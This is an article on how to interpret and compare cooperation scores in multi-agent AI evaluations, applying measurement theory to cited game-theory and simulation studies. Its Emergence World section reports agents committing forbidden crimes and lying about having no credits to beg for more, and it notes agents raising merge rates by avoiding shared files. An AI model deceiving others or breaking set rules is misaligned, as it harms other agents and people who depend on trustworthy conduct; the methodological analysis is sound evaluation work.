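# Interpreting and comparing cooperation scores in multi-agent AI evaluations

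## What cooperation scores and measurement scales are

Researchers who study how AI agents treat one another usually have the agents play a game and then report a number. The number may be the share of moves that were cooperative, the points an agent earned, its place in a ranking, or a mark from a judge. A cooperation score is any number that someone reports as showing how much, or how well, AI agents cooperate. People use these scores to say that one model is more cooperative than another, ten points better, or twice as cooperative. Only some of these comparisons make sense, and measurement theory, which developed in physics and psychology, offers a way to tell which ones do.

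*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared human players with several language models. The humans cooperated in 56.1 per cent of their decisions when they kept the same partner and in 28.5 per cent when partners changed. These decisions give two correct ratios, depending on whether one counts cooperation or defection, the move that withholds cooperation. People cooperated about twice as often with a fixed partner, but they defected only about 1.6 times as often with changing partners (71.5 per cent of decisions, compared with 43.9 per cent).

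The gap between counting cooperation and counting defection can be far larger. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation across providers and generations*, tested 25 models on 38 games and reported a 48-fold divergence in cooperation, from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The divergence in defection (98.5 against 28.5 per cent) is only about 3.5-fold. Affonso also warns that an organisation upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would meet a model that defects 33 times more frequently. That cannot be right, because GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3 per cent of the time, and no model could defect much more than twice as often as that. On Affonso's rates, GPT-5 Mini defects about 1.9 times as often as GPT-4o Mini. The figure of 33 is roughly the ratio between the *cooperation* rates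 of GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano.

### A small game

Most of the games in these evaluations are social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. In the best known, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and each receives a numerical payoff that depends on both players' choices. The focal agent is the one being evaluated, and its co-player is whoever it plays with. Welfare is the combined payoff of all agents, usually their sum.

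| Focal agent | Co-player | Focal agent's payoff | Co-player's payoff | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| cooperates | defects | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| defects | cooperates | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| defects | defects | 1 | 1 | 2 |

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses these payoffs in a benchmark of language models. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns a player one point more (3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, 1 instead of 0 against a defector) and leaves the other player with two points fewer. Two players who each follow their own interest therefore get 1 each when they could have had 2. Other researchers use different numbers. Affonso's version gives each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. Points are therefore not directly comparable between studies.

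### Behaviour, disposition, capability and outcome

Suppose agents A and B each play ten rounds against a co-player that always cooperates. A cooperates in eight rounds and B in four. A earns a lower payoff than B, 22 points to 26, but group welfare is about 12 per cent higher in A's game, at 38 points to 34. A is therefore "twice as cooperative" as B only if the score counts cooperative moves.

A tally of moves describes behaviour and welfare describes an outcome, but readers of an evaluation often want to know about the agent's underlying disposition or capability. A disposition is what the agent tends to do, including in untested situations. A capability is what the agent can bring about when it tries, such as finding and maintaining an arrangement that benefits everyone.

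Affonso reads cooperation rates as evidence of "cooperative disposition", but points out that two different kinds of cooperation can produce identical overall rates. In games of ten rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time in the last round, when the co-player could no longer retaliate. Google's Gemini 3 Pro stayed above 54 per cent through round nine and then fell to zero. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation in itself while Gemini cooperates only as long as it benefits, but allows that the Anthropic models may simply not be inclined to reason backwards from the last round. Scores may also depend on the co-players. GPT-5 Nano played against other language models as well as fixed strategies such as "always defect", whereas Claude Opus 4.6 met only the fixed strategies, which may explain some of the difference between their scores.

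A less capable model can even cooperate more often. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points. In single-round games with no further arrangements, GPT-4o, the oldest model in the set, cooperated about half the time in three of the four games, while the other five models defected almost always. GPT-4o also had the lowest average payoff, −0.132, compared with 0.085 to 0.143 for the others, on a normalised score where 0 is universal defection and 1 is universal cooperation. In some cases GPT-4o recognised in its written reasoning that one move was better whatever the others did, but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Its frequent cooperation is therefore poor evidence of skill at cooperating, and not clearly evidence of goodwill either.

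Outcomes depend on the rules as much as on the agents. When Tewolde and colleagues let six models sign contracts that moved points between players, the same models' average payoff rose from 0.072 to 0.801. Tewolde and colleagues also state that in games of this kind, an agent's performance can be measured only relative to a population of other agents.

### Scale types

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, defined measurement as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules, and different rules yield different kinds of scale. He was responding to a committee that the British Association for the Advancement of Science had appointed in 1932 to consider whether human sensation could be measured. The committee used a loudness scale that Stevens, a psychologist, had helped build as its test case, and it failed to agree after seven years of debate. Stevens argued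 that the disagreement was about the meaning of the word "measurement".

Stevens identified a scale's type by asking which changes to its numbers keep all the information they carry. Such a change, like converting metres to feet, is called an admissible transformation. The scale type describes how much of the numbers carries information, and the wider the range of admissible transformations, the less information they carry. Stevens named four types, and later theorists added a fifth, the absolute scale, which Luce and Suppes illustrate with counting in *Representational Measurement Theory*.

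| Scale type | What carries information | Admissible transformations | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | same or different | any one-to-one relabelling | numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | order | any change that preserves order | hardness of minerals |
| Interval | order and differences | *x′* = *ax* + *b*, with *a* > 0 | Celsius temperature, calendar dates |
| Ratio | order, differences and ratios | *x′* = *ax*, with *a* > 0 | length, age |
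| Absolute | the number itself | none except *x′* = *x* | the population of a state |

Ratio scales have a natural zero, which marks the absence of the quantity. Age, for example, is zero at birth whether we count in years or weeks. The zeros of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales are set by convention and fall at different temperatures.

Stevens classed counting as a ratio scale. Luce and Suppes call it absolute because counting the things in a collection requires no choices, not even of a unit. They also call probability absolute, and their argument uses the definition of independence. Two events are independent when the probability of both equals the product of their separate probabilities. By this definition, an event that is certain to happen is independent of itself, so its probability *p* must satisfy *p* = *p* × *p*. Only 0 and 1 do, and the impossible event has probability 0, so certainty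 must have probability 1 and can't be rescaled to 50. The disagreement between Stevens and his successors doesn't affect whether one count can be called twice another, since ratios are meaningful on both kinds of scale.

A claim is meaningful, in the technical sense, if its truth does not change under any admissible transformation. The claim that 20 °C is twice as warm as 10 °C fails this test, because in Fahrenheit the temperatures are 68 and 50, and 68 is only 1.36 times 50. The claim that the step from 10 to 20 °C is twice the step from 20 to 25 °C still holds in Fahrenheit, where the steps are 18 and 9 degrees. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) makes the same point with lengths, arguing that a conclusion should not depend on the choice between inches and centimetres because both are equally legitimate.

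Whether it is meaningful to call one agent "twice as cooperative" as another depends on what the score represents. Suppose agent A cooperated in 80 per cent of its moves and agent B in 40 per cent. If the score represents the frequency of cooperative moves, "twice" is meaningful, because a proportion is on an absolute scale. Now suppose the percentages are used as signs of disposition, and we know only that a higher percentage goes with a stronger disposition. Squaring the scores is then admissible, because it keeps their order. The scores become 0.64 and 0.16, which makes A four times as cooperative as B. Since the ratio changed while the agents stayed the same, neither "twice" nor "four times" was a fact about their dispositions. Payoffs usually have an arbitrary zero, so their ratios usually aren't meaningful either.

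### One number, two scales

A number's scale type depends on the property that someone takes it to measure. Luce and Suppes make a similar point about ability tests. Testers count correct answers and adjust the count statistically to fit a population, but in Luce and Suppes's view this does not measure an attribute in the sense of their theory, because nobody has stated and tested the laws that the attribute would have to obey. They do not discuss AI agents, but the same seems to apply to a cooperation rate, which counts moves accurately but has not been shown to measure anything else.

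Length is the standard example of what the missing laws would look like. When two rods are laid end to end, their lengths must add, so *f*(*a* ∘ *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*), where *f* gives the length of a rod and ∘ stands for laying end to end. The operation must also meet other conditions, such as giving the same length whichever rod comes first. Given several conditions of this kind, one can prove that suitable numbers exist and that only the choice of unit is arbitrary, which makes length a ratio scale. It is hard to say what the equivalent operation would be for two cooperative dispositions. There are other routes to an interval or ratio scale, and Stevens insisted that physical addition is not the basis of all measurement. But every route needs evidence about how the property itself behaves, beyond the fact that someone has assigned numbers to it.

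Even for an ordering, Luce and Suppes require that one can compare any two objects, and that if *a* has at least as much of the property as *b*, and *b* as much as *c*, then *a* has at least as much as *c*. A single list of cooperation rates meets both requirements, as any list of numbers does, but different conditions can produce lists that rank the models differently. In Affonso's data, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after a co-player had cooperated, compared with 14.3 per cent for Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B. After a co-player had defected, the figures were 4.5 per cent for Claude and 22.2 per cent for LLaMA. If these rates held, LLaMA would have the higher overall cooperation rate against any co-player that defected more than about 82 per cent of the time. So ranking models by their disposition to cooperate requires either stating the kind of co-player or arguing that one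 kind is the right test.

### The dispute over permissible statistics

Stevens concluded from his scheme that researchers should use only statistics that are invariant under a scale's admissible transformations. Under this rule, medians and percentiles suit ordinal data, means and standard deviations need an interval scale, and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) needs a ratio scale. Williams (2021) notes in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* that most researchers and students in psychology still learn some version of this rule.

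Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, explain why comparing averages can mislead when scores only give a ranking. If a mathematics test only ranks children, squaring the marks is harmless because it preserves the ranking, but it may change the result of comparing boys' and girls' averages. The same can happen with cooperation scores. In an invented example, one developer's three models have disposition scores of 1, 5 and 10, and another's have 5, 6 and 7. The second developer has the higher mean, 6 against about 5.3, but squaring all the scores puts the first developer ahead, 42 to about 36.7. The second developer has the higher median both before and after squaring.

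Stevens was less strict about averaging ordinal data than his reputation suggests. He conceded that psychologists' "illegal" averages often led to fruitful results, and thought that outlawing them would probably serve no good purpose, but he asked for caution about the conclusions drawn from them.

The most famous attack on Stevens's rule is a humorous story, Lord (1953), *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*. In it, a retired professor sells shirt numbers to college football teams from a vending machine. The numbers only identify players, so they are nominal. The professor hears that someone has tampered with the machine, and then the freshmen complain that their numbers are too low. A statistician finds that the numbers originally in the machine average 54.3, with a standard deviation of 16.0, while the freshmen's 1,600 numbers average 50.3. The gap of 4 is a quarter of a standard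 deviation, and multiplying by the square root of 1,600 gives a test value of 10. A value that large arises by chance less than one time in a hundred, whatever the distribution of the numbers. The professor protests that nobody may add football numbers, and the statistician replies that "the numbers don't remember where they came from". Stevens's rule forbids the test, but the test usefully shows that the freshmen's low numbers are unlikely to be due to chance.

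Some statisticians took this to show that scale type has no bearing on statistics, because a test is used to check whether some numbers are a random sample from a larger set, whatever those numbers measure. Others observed that, in practice, forbidden statistics usually agree with permitted ones. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) also rejected the rule in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*. Their argument, as Zand Scholten and Borsboom report it, is that real data often fit none of Stevens's types neatly, and that scale type is not a characteristic of data, since the same numbers can relate to different properties at different levels.

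Several defenders of Stevens replied with examples in which arithmetic on labels gives absurd results. These show that such arithmetic can mislead, but they don't explain why Lord's conclusion was sensible. Zand Scholten and Borsboom give a better answer, which accepts the last of Velleman and Wilkinson's points. The shirt numbers stand for two properties. They identify the players, and for that purpose they are nominal. They also reflect the machine's bias towards low numbers, which is what the statistician's conclusion was about. This bias has more structure than a label. For example, if one draws alternately from two machines, the average of the draws falls halfway between the averages of the two. From this and similar facts Zand Scholten and Borsboom derive an interval scale, on which means are permissible, so the statistician did follow Stevens's rules.

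I think this reply weakens the rule, because if we may look for whichever property makes a calculation permissible, the rule hardly forbids any calculations.

A scale type restricts the conclusions researchers can draw rather than the tests they can run. Zand Scholten and Borsboom more or less say this when they urge researchers to worry about the validity of their inferences and not the admissibility of their tests. They also admit that researchers can almost never be certain of a scale type. They advise committing to one with plausible arguments, then checking whether the conclusion would still hold under a different but equally good choice of numbers.

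An agent in a cooperation evaluation resembles the vending machine in that it issues moves, though none of these authors had AI agents in mind. Its cooperation rate is the average of those moves, with each cooperative move scored 1 and each defection 0. A statistician doesn't need a theory of cooperation to validly test whether two sets of moves came from equally biased machines. Affonso's confidence intervals around each model's rate are calculations of this sort. They concern how often a model issued cooperative moves in certain games against certain co-players. Reaching a conclusion about the model's disposition requires a further inference, which more data of the same kind will not supply. Another million rounds would narrow the uncertainty around 71.5 and 1.5 per cent, but "48 times as cooperative" would still be a statement about moves.

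## Counting cooperative acts

The most direct way to score cooperation is to decide which acts are cooperative and count how often an agent performs them, usually dividing by the number of chances it had. Ratios between these scores meaningfully describe behavior, but they are easy to misread.

### Rates and shares

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, had six copies of a language model play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against one another. After *r* rounds, an agent's cooperation rate is

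*p* = (1/*r*) × Σ I(action in round *i* = cooperate)

where the sum runs over all *r* rounds, and I is 1 if the agent cooperated in round *i* and 0 if it defected. Tonini and Galke also calculated the rate for first rounds alone, when agents did not know whom they were facing. The choice of rounds matters. In a tournament without teams, a model called Cogito cooperated in 50 per cent of all rounds but 61 per cent of first rounds.

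Public goods games extend the dilemma to larger groups. Each agent decides how many tokens to put into a shared pool, and the game multiplies the pool and divides it equally among everyone, including those who gave nothing. Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Stories*, gave four agents ten tokens each in every one of five rounds, after priming them with bedtime stories, some of them about teamwork. The pool grew by a factor of 1.5, so each token returned 0.375 to the agent that gave it and 1.5 to the group as a whole. The researchers scored each group by its share of possible contributions:

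share = (all tokens contributed) / (*N* × *R* × *T*)

where *N* is the number of agents, *R* the number of rounds and *T* the tokens per agent per round. The denominator here is 4 × 5 × 10 = 200, so a group that contributed 120 tokens would score 0.6.

When agents can only give everything or nothing, as in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), the contribution share and the cooperation rate are the same. Otherwise they can differ. In a hypothetical example, every agent in one group gives five of its ten tokens, while in another group half the agents give all ten and half give none. Both groups have a contribution share of 50 per cent. If only a full contribution counts as cooperation, the first group's cooperation rate is zero and the second's is 50 per cent. *The Memory Curse* (2026) similarly counts only the most cooperative option as cooperation, even in a game with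 more than two options, so a half-generous choice counts the same as a selfish one.

What a score of zero means also depends on which acts the researcher counts. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), agents can keep their tokens, put them into a pool for their own group of four, or put them into a pool that all ten players share. The main score is the average contribution to the group pool, so an agent that gave everything to the wider pool would score zero, the same as one that kept everything.

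Cooperation scores also differ in their denominators. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), agents contribute a proportion of their current wealth, which carries over between rounds, and the pool triples. If all ten agents give their initial 10 tokens in round one, each starts round two with 30. An agent that then gives nothing has given an average of 50 per cent of its wealth per round, but only 10 of the 40 tokens it could have given, or 25 per cent. Großmann and colleagues changed their denominator when they made one of the four agents a permanent free-rider. They divided by the contributions that the other three could make, so the score covers only the agents that had a choice. Three fully generous agents would score 1.0, rather than the 0.75 they would score if the whole group were counted.

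The sacrifice involved in giving a token also differs between games. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), ten agents can each contribute up to 20 tokens, and the game multiplies the pool by five. For each token given, the giver loses half a token and the group receives five. In Großmann and colleagues' game, the giver loses 0.625 of a token and the group receives 1.5. An agent that gives half its tokens gets the same score in either game, but in the first it benefits the group far more and loses less per token.

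### One gap, several ratios

As with Affonso's models, the ratio between two agents depends on whether one counts cooperation or defection. Comparing their odds of cooperating (the probability of cooperating divided by the probability of defecting) gives a third ratio. In another invented example, agent A cooperates 90 per cent of the time and agent B 60 per cent. A then cooperates 1.5 times as often as B, B defects four times as often as A, and A's odds of cooperating are six times B's.

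| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | 90% | 60% | A cooperates 1.5 times as often |
| Defection rate | 10% | 40% | B defects 4 times as often |
| Odds of cooperating | 9 | 1.5 | A's odds are 6 times B's |

The ratio of the odds is the product of the other two (1.5 × 4 = 6), and it has the advantage of staying the same size if we count defections instead. On the log-odds scale, A is about 1.79 above B for cooperation and 1.79 below B for defection. But readers can easily mistake "six times the odds" for "six times as often".

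Phi4, another model that Tonini and Galke tested, cooperated in 13 per cent of rounds when it played only against a rival team and in 43 per cent when it also played against its own team-mates. When it also played against team-mates, it cooperated 3.3 times as often and its odds of cooperating were five times as high. When it played only against rivals, it defected 1.5 times as often.

Which ratio matters depends on the consequences of the acts. If each defection takes one point from a partner, B does four times as much damage as A. If a joint project succeeds only when an agent cooperates ten times in a row, and its moves are independent, A completes about 35 per cent of projects and B about 0.6 per cent, a 58-fold difference. A reader can calculate all of these figures from the two rates, but cannot recover the rates if told only that A is "six times" better.

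### Floors and ceilings

A rate cannot fall below 0 or rise above 100 per cent, which complicates comparisons of improvement. Suppose a new prompt raises one agent's cooperation rate from 50 to 70 per cent and another's from 90 to 98 per cent. The first agent gained more points (20 against 8), but the second could have gained at most 10. The first agent's defections fell by 40 per cent and the second's by 80 per cent. Which agent the prompt helped more therefore depends on whether improvement is measured by points gained, the proportional reduction in defections, or the change in the odds of cooperation.

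Agents that score at the same limit may also differ in ways the score cannot show. Most of the models that Tewolde and colleagues tested almost always defected in single-round games, so those games could hardly show which model was closest to cooperating. A harder or easier game might distinguish them.

A rate of exactly zero causes a further problem for ratios, because no other rate can be expressed as a multiple of it. A zero may also only mean that the researcher observed too few actions. If an agent breaks no rules in 1,000 independent actions, its true rate of rule-breaking could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

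### Opportunities to misbehave

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, every move is a chance to cooperate, so the cooperation rate is the number of cooperative moves divided by the total number of moves. Open-ended simulations have no built-in count of chances to cooperate. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days and repeated the experiment with a different model running the agents each time. The agents had to obtain energy to survive and could vote on laws. The rules forbade violence, theft and arson, but the agents had tools for all three. The researchers counted every successful punch, theft and arson attack as a crime.

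The crime totals below come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own report on the experiment, and the rates per action come from Akkil and colleagues. The daily figures are the totals divided by the number of days.

| Model running all ten agents | Crimes | Time covered | Crimes per day | Crimes per 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 15 days | 46 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | about 4 days | 46 | 4.6 |
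| GPT-5 Mini | 2 | up to 7 days | about 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 15 days | 0 | 0 |

Gemini's society committed 3.7 times as many crimes as Grok's, but only because it lasted longer. All of Grok's agents had died after about four days, and until then the two societies committed crimes at the same daily rate. Since Gemini's agents all survived while Grok's were dying, Grok probably had more crimes per living agent per day, though Gemini had slightly more per action.

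The effect is even clearer with GPT-5 Mini. Gemini's total is about 340 times GPT-5 Mini's, but its rate per action is only about 13 times as high. Much of the gap in the totals arose because GPT-5 Mini's agents did very little. Their inactivity was not good conduct, since they died within a week because they failed to do what survival required.

Akkil and colleagues say they used cumulative counts so that readers could see when crimes came in bursts and when they levelled off. This justifies plotting counts over time, but not comparing final totals between societies that lasted for different periods. The researchers also warn against ranking models on these results, which come from one representative run per world. Combining the company's report with the paper requires caution too, because the report gives 352 crimes for a fifth world with a mixture of models, while the paper gives 237.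 The totals and the rates in the table may therefore describe different runs.

The number of actions is also an imperfect denominator. An agent can punch or rob only someone in the same place, and can burn a building only when the agent is there. An agent that spends the day alone at home writing its diary adds to the number of actions but has no one to punch or rob. A better denominator would be the number of turns in which at least one criminal tool would have worked.

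The same problem affects a finding that counts against Claude. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' statements against records of their credits, the simulation's currency, to find agents that begged for more by falsely claiming to have none. They confirmed 18 cases in Claude's world, 4 in Grok's and 3 in Gemini's, and described Claude's world as the most deceptive. But Claude's world lasted 15 days and Grok's about four, so the daily rates were similar, at 1.2 and roughly 1. The contrast with Gemini, whose ten agents also survived for the full period, is more informative, although the researchers call their counts lower bounds because their checks did not cover every world equally well.

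### Budgets and search areas

Counts of a group's output raise similar questions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview searched 15 open-source software projects for security vulnerabilities. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents that searched assigned sections of the code independently. The coordinated agents found 266 vulnerabilities, and the independent agents found 21.

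That is nearly 13 times as many, but the coordinated agents also generated 27 million tokens (units of text), compared with 6.5 million for the independent agents. The coordinated agents found about 9.9 vulnerabilities per million tokens, compared with 3.2 for the independent agents, so their advantage per token was about threefold. They could also search anywhere, and roughly half of their findings were outside the core directories to which Anthropic had restricted the independent agents. When Anthropic counted only vulnerabilities in those directories, it judged the two methods "comparable" in tokens per vulnerability.

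The published figures suggest that the coordinated agents may still have an advantage. Counting only half of their 266 findings gives 133, or about 4.9 per million tokens, which is still 1.5 times the independent agents' rate. This may understate the coordinated agents' rate, since it excludes their findings outside the core directories but includes the tokens they used there. However, "roughly half" is too imprecise to support an exact ratio. It is clearer that the two methods found different vulnerabilities, since only 12 of the combined 275 appeared in both sets. Freedom to choose where to search may explain this difference just as well as coordination, because the experiment changed both at once.

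Agents can also influence the denominators of their own scores. In a second experiment, Anthropic asked groups of agents to build a computer game and measured the fraction of their pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) that they merged. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, while the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 merged few. But the agents that merged most of theirs did so largely by keeping to their own files, where conflicts rarely arise.

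Agents can raise their merge rate by avoiding situations in which cooperation is difficult, so Anthropic also measured code sharing. For each file an agent worked on, this is the proportion that other agents wrote. The agent's overall score averages these proportions, giving more weight to files of which it wrote a larger share. A score of zero means that the agent worked only on files that no other agent touched. Among the five models tested, only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing.

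### Counting the actions that helped

Some researchers count actions by their effects instead of their type. In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave teams of 3 to 20 agents joint tasks in an online role-playing game. They argued that a team can succeed with poor collaboration, for instance if one agent does all the work. They proposed a score called Causal Collaboration Effectiveness (CCE), which is the fraction of a team's actions that contributed to success.

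In one task, a lumberjack, a woodworker and a wizard must produce a magic staff. The woodworker turns logs into sticks, and the wizard can make the staff from five sticks and a bead. The scoring works as follows:

1. A language model acting as judge reads the list of actions and picks out the last ones that directly achieved the goal, such as crafting the staff.
2. The judge then goes backwards through the rounds. In each round it marks any action that enabled an action it has already marked. Making sticks enabled the staff, and handing over logs enabled the sticks.
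3. Each newly marked action can in turn bring in earlier ones, until the judge reaches the first round.
4. CCE is the number of marked actions divided by the number of all actions. In the published example, 12 of 27 actions contributed, so the score is 0.444.

The result is a graph in which each action is a point and an arrow runs from *x* to *y* if *x* enabled *y*. The contributing actions are the final actions and every action with a chain of arrows leading to one of them. Chat messages count as actions, and every action has equal weight. Under the formal definition, an earlier action must be necessary for a later one, but the judge's instructions are looser and include anything "even somewhat helpful". Shu and colleagues therefore describe CCE as an upper bound on the fraction of useful actions.

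A team that fails its task receives a CCE of 0 by definition, whatever its members did. If a task requires killing three monsters, a team that works together well but kills only two gets the same score as a team that wanders aimlessly. A model's average CCE is therefore its success rate multiplied by its average CCE on the tasks it solved.

| Model | Tasks solved | CCE, all tasks | CCE, solved tasks |
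|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 0.320 | 0.609 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 0.294 | 0.653 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 0.206 | 0.571 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20% | 0.125 | about 0.625 |

Shu and colleagues give the last column for the first three models and point out that Claude overtakes Gemini there. DeepSeek's figure, 0.125 divided by 0.20, moves it from last place to second. This casts doubt on their statement that nearly 88 per cent of DeepSeek's actions were wasted, because on the tasks it solved, only about 37 per cent were. Most of the remaining "waste" comes from scoring failed tasks as zero. The last column isn't a fair ranking either, because each model solved a different set of tasks, and DeepSeek may have solved mainly easy ones.

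Even on solved tasks, the CCE score can be the same whether one agent did all the useful work or the team shared it. If three agents take nine actions each, the score is 9/27 whether one agent contributed nine useful actions or each agent contributed three. Shu and colleagues interpret a score near 1/*N*, for a team of *N* agents, as a sign that one agent did all the useful work. To tell the two cases apart, they also calculate the fraction of each agent's own actions that contributed.

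The choice of judge affects the ratios between models' scores more than the models' ranking. Shu and colleagues ran the scoring with three judges, and the four models ranked in the same order each time. However, Gemini's average CCE was 2.6 times DeepSeek's with the original judge, 3.3 times with the second and 2.2 times with the third.

### Rates belong to pairings

An agent's cooperation rate also depends on whom it played against, as it did for Claude and LLaMA in Affonso's data. The same strategy can produce very different rates. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Over ten rounds, it cooperates 100 per cent of the time with another tit-for-tat player and 10 per cent of the time with a player that always defects. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects once by accident, they take turns retaliating, and each cooperates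 only half the time from then on.

Language models also behave differently with different partners. In Akkil and colleagues' mixed world, where four models shared a town, Grok's agents committed crimes in 0.4 per cent of their actions, compared with 4.6 per cent when all ten agents ran on Grok. Claude's agents committed no crimes in the all-Claude world but 3 in 8,168 actions (0.04 per cent) in the mixed one. The researchers suggest that the other agents' norms reduced crime among Grok's agents and slightly increased it among Claude's.

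That may be right, but more than the partners changed. Each agent had a role, and Grok's three agents filled only three of the ten roles in the mixed world. Agents on the same model also differed greatly. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes, while the third, a "conflict mediator", committed 3. Roles don't explain everything, since the "risk researcher" had a rate of 0.07 per cent when it ran on Claude in the mixed world and 3.6 per cent when it ran on Grok among other Grok agents. However, both the model and the other agents changed in that comparison.

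Cooperation rates in Tonini and Galke's tournaments also have a mixture of causes. With two teams of three, the tournament against rivals alone had nine pairings, all between teams. The combined tournament added six pairings between team-mates, and the researchers attribute its higher cooperation rates mainly to these. Agents could also leave a match early and use their remaining rounds elsewhere, which gave them some influence over which partners counted most in their averages. But partners cannot fully explain the difference, because in first rounds, when agents did not know which team they were facing, Phi4 cooperated 43 per cent of the time in the combined tournament and 29 per cent in the one against rivals. The instructions also differed, since agents in the combined tournament had to pursue a high personal score as well as a high group score.

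Großmann and colleagues better isolated the effect of partners when they introduced their permanent free-rider. The other three agents had the same stories and rules as before, but contributed a smaller share of their tokens, whichever story they had read.

To compare two agents, a researcher has to give them the same co-players, and the result applies to those co-players. A co-player with a fixed strategy can still make different moves against each agent. For example, if two agents each play against tit-for-tat and only one defects early, they will soon face different behaviour, because tit-for-tat copies its opponent's previous move.

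## Scores computed from payoffs

Counting moves shows how often an agent cooperated, but not what anyone gained from it, so many evaluations report points instead. These evaluations add up the points the agents earned, compare the total with the best possible total, or measure how evenly the agents shared it. Whether these calculations make sense depends on what the points represent. Game theorists usually take payoffs to represent an agent's preferences, and preferences determine the numbers much less fully than most scores require.

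### Utility

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to turn preferences into numbers, called utilities, by looking at choices between gambles. In the small Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, the focal agent's outcomes, from best to worst, are exploiting a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and being exploited. Suppose we know only this order. We can find numbers for the outcomes as follows:

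1. Give the worst outcome any number and the best outcome any higher number, such as 0 and 3.
2. Offer the agent a choice between mutual cooperation for certain and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. Vary the odds until the agent has no preference.
3. If this happens when the best outcome has a two-thirds chance, mutual cooperation is worth 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 0 = 2.
4. Do the same for mutual defection. If the agent has no preference at a one-third chance, mutual defection is worth 1.

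Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's choices are consistent in certain ways, such numbers exist, and the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Only the first step involves free choices. Starting from 10 and 40 instead of 0 and 3 gives utilities of 10, 20, 30 and 40, which describe the same preferences.

We may replace any utility *u* with *au* + *b*, where *a* is positive, so utility is an interval scale with no natural zero. The procedure also deals with one agent at a time, so each agent has its own *a* and *b*, and different agents' units are not necessarily equal.

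Adding a constant to a player's payoffs or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't affect what a self-interested agent should do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own, and it remains an equilibrium even if the changes to payoffs differ between players. Researchers write *T* for the temptation payoff (3 here), *R* for the reward of mutual cooperation (2), *P* for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and *S* for the sucker's payoff (0). *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) includes a proof that the order of these four payoffs stays the same under any shift and positive rescaling.

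The paper also describes a case in which rescaling matters. In a training method called MATE, agents reward one another with tokens of a fixed value, and mutual cooperation is rational only if a token is worth at least *P* − *S* and at least (*T* − *R*)/3. In the small game this means 1 point. If we multiply the payoffs by 10 but leave the tokens at 1 point, mutual cooperation is no longer rational, because a token must now be worth 10 points. Rescaling is harmless only when it applies to all of an agent's rewards, including the tokens.

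### The price of anarchy

A common way to score a group is to divide the highest possible welfare by the welfare at equilibrium. Computer scientists call this ratio the price of anarchy, and use the worst equilibrium if there are several. In the small game, total welfare is 4 if both players cooperate and 2 if both defect. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so the price of anarchy is 4/2 = 2.

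| Change to every payoff | Highest welfare | Equilibrium welfare | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| multiply by 10 | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| add 10 | 24 | 22 | about 1.09 |
| subtract 1 | 2 | 0 | undefined |

All four rows describe the same preferences. Apt and Schäfer (2011) point out in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* that the price of anarchy stays the same when all payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number, but can change when a constant is added to them. "Selfishness doubles the cost" or "halves the welfare" is therefore not a meaningful claim about utilities.

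*Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which drivers must use an access road before they choose between two routes. Lengthening the access road adds the same travel time to both routes, so it doesn't change anyone's choice. But it brings the price of anarchy closer to 1, so the traffic is rated as more efficient even though every journey takes longer.

*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) evaluates language models using the inverse of the ratio as its main measure of collective welfare. It divides the final welfare by the optimum, so 1 is the best score. Mutual defection in the small game would score 0.5 on this version, or 0.92 if we first added 10 to every payoff.

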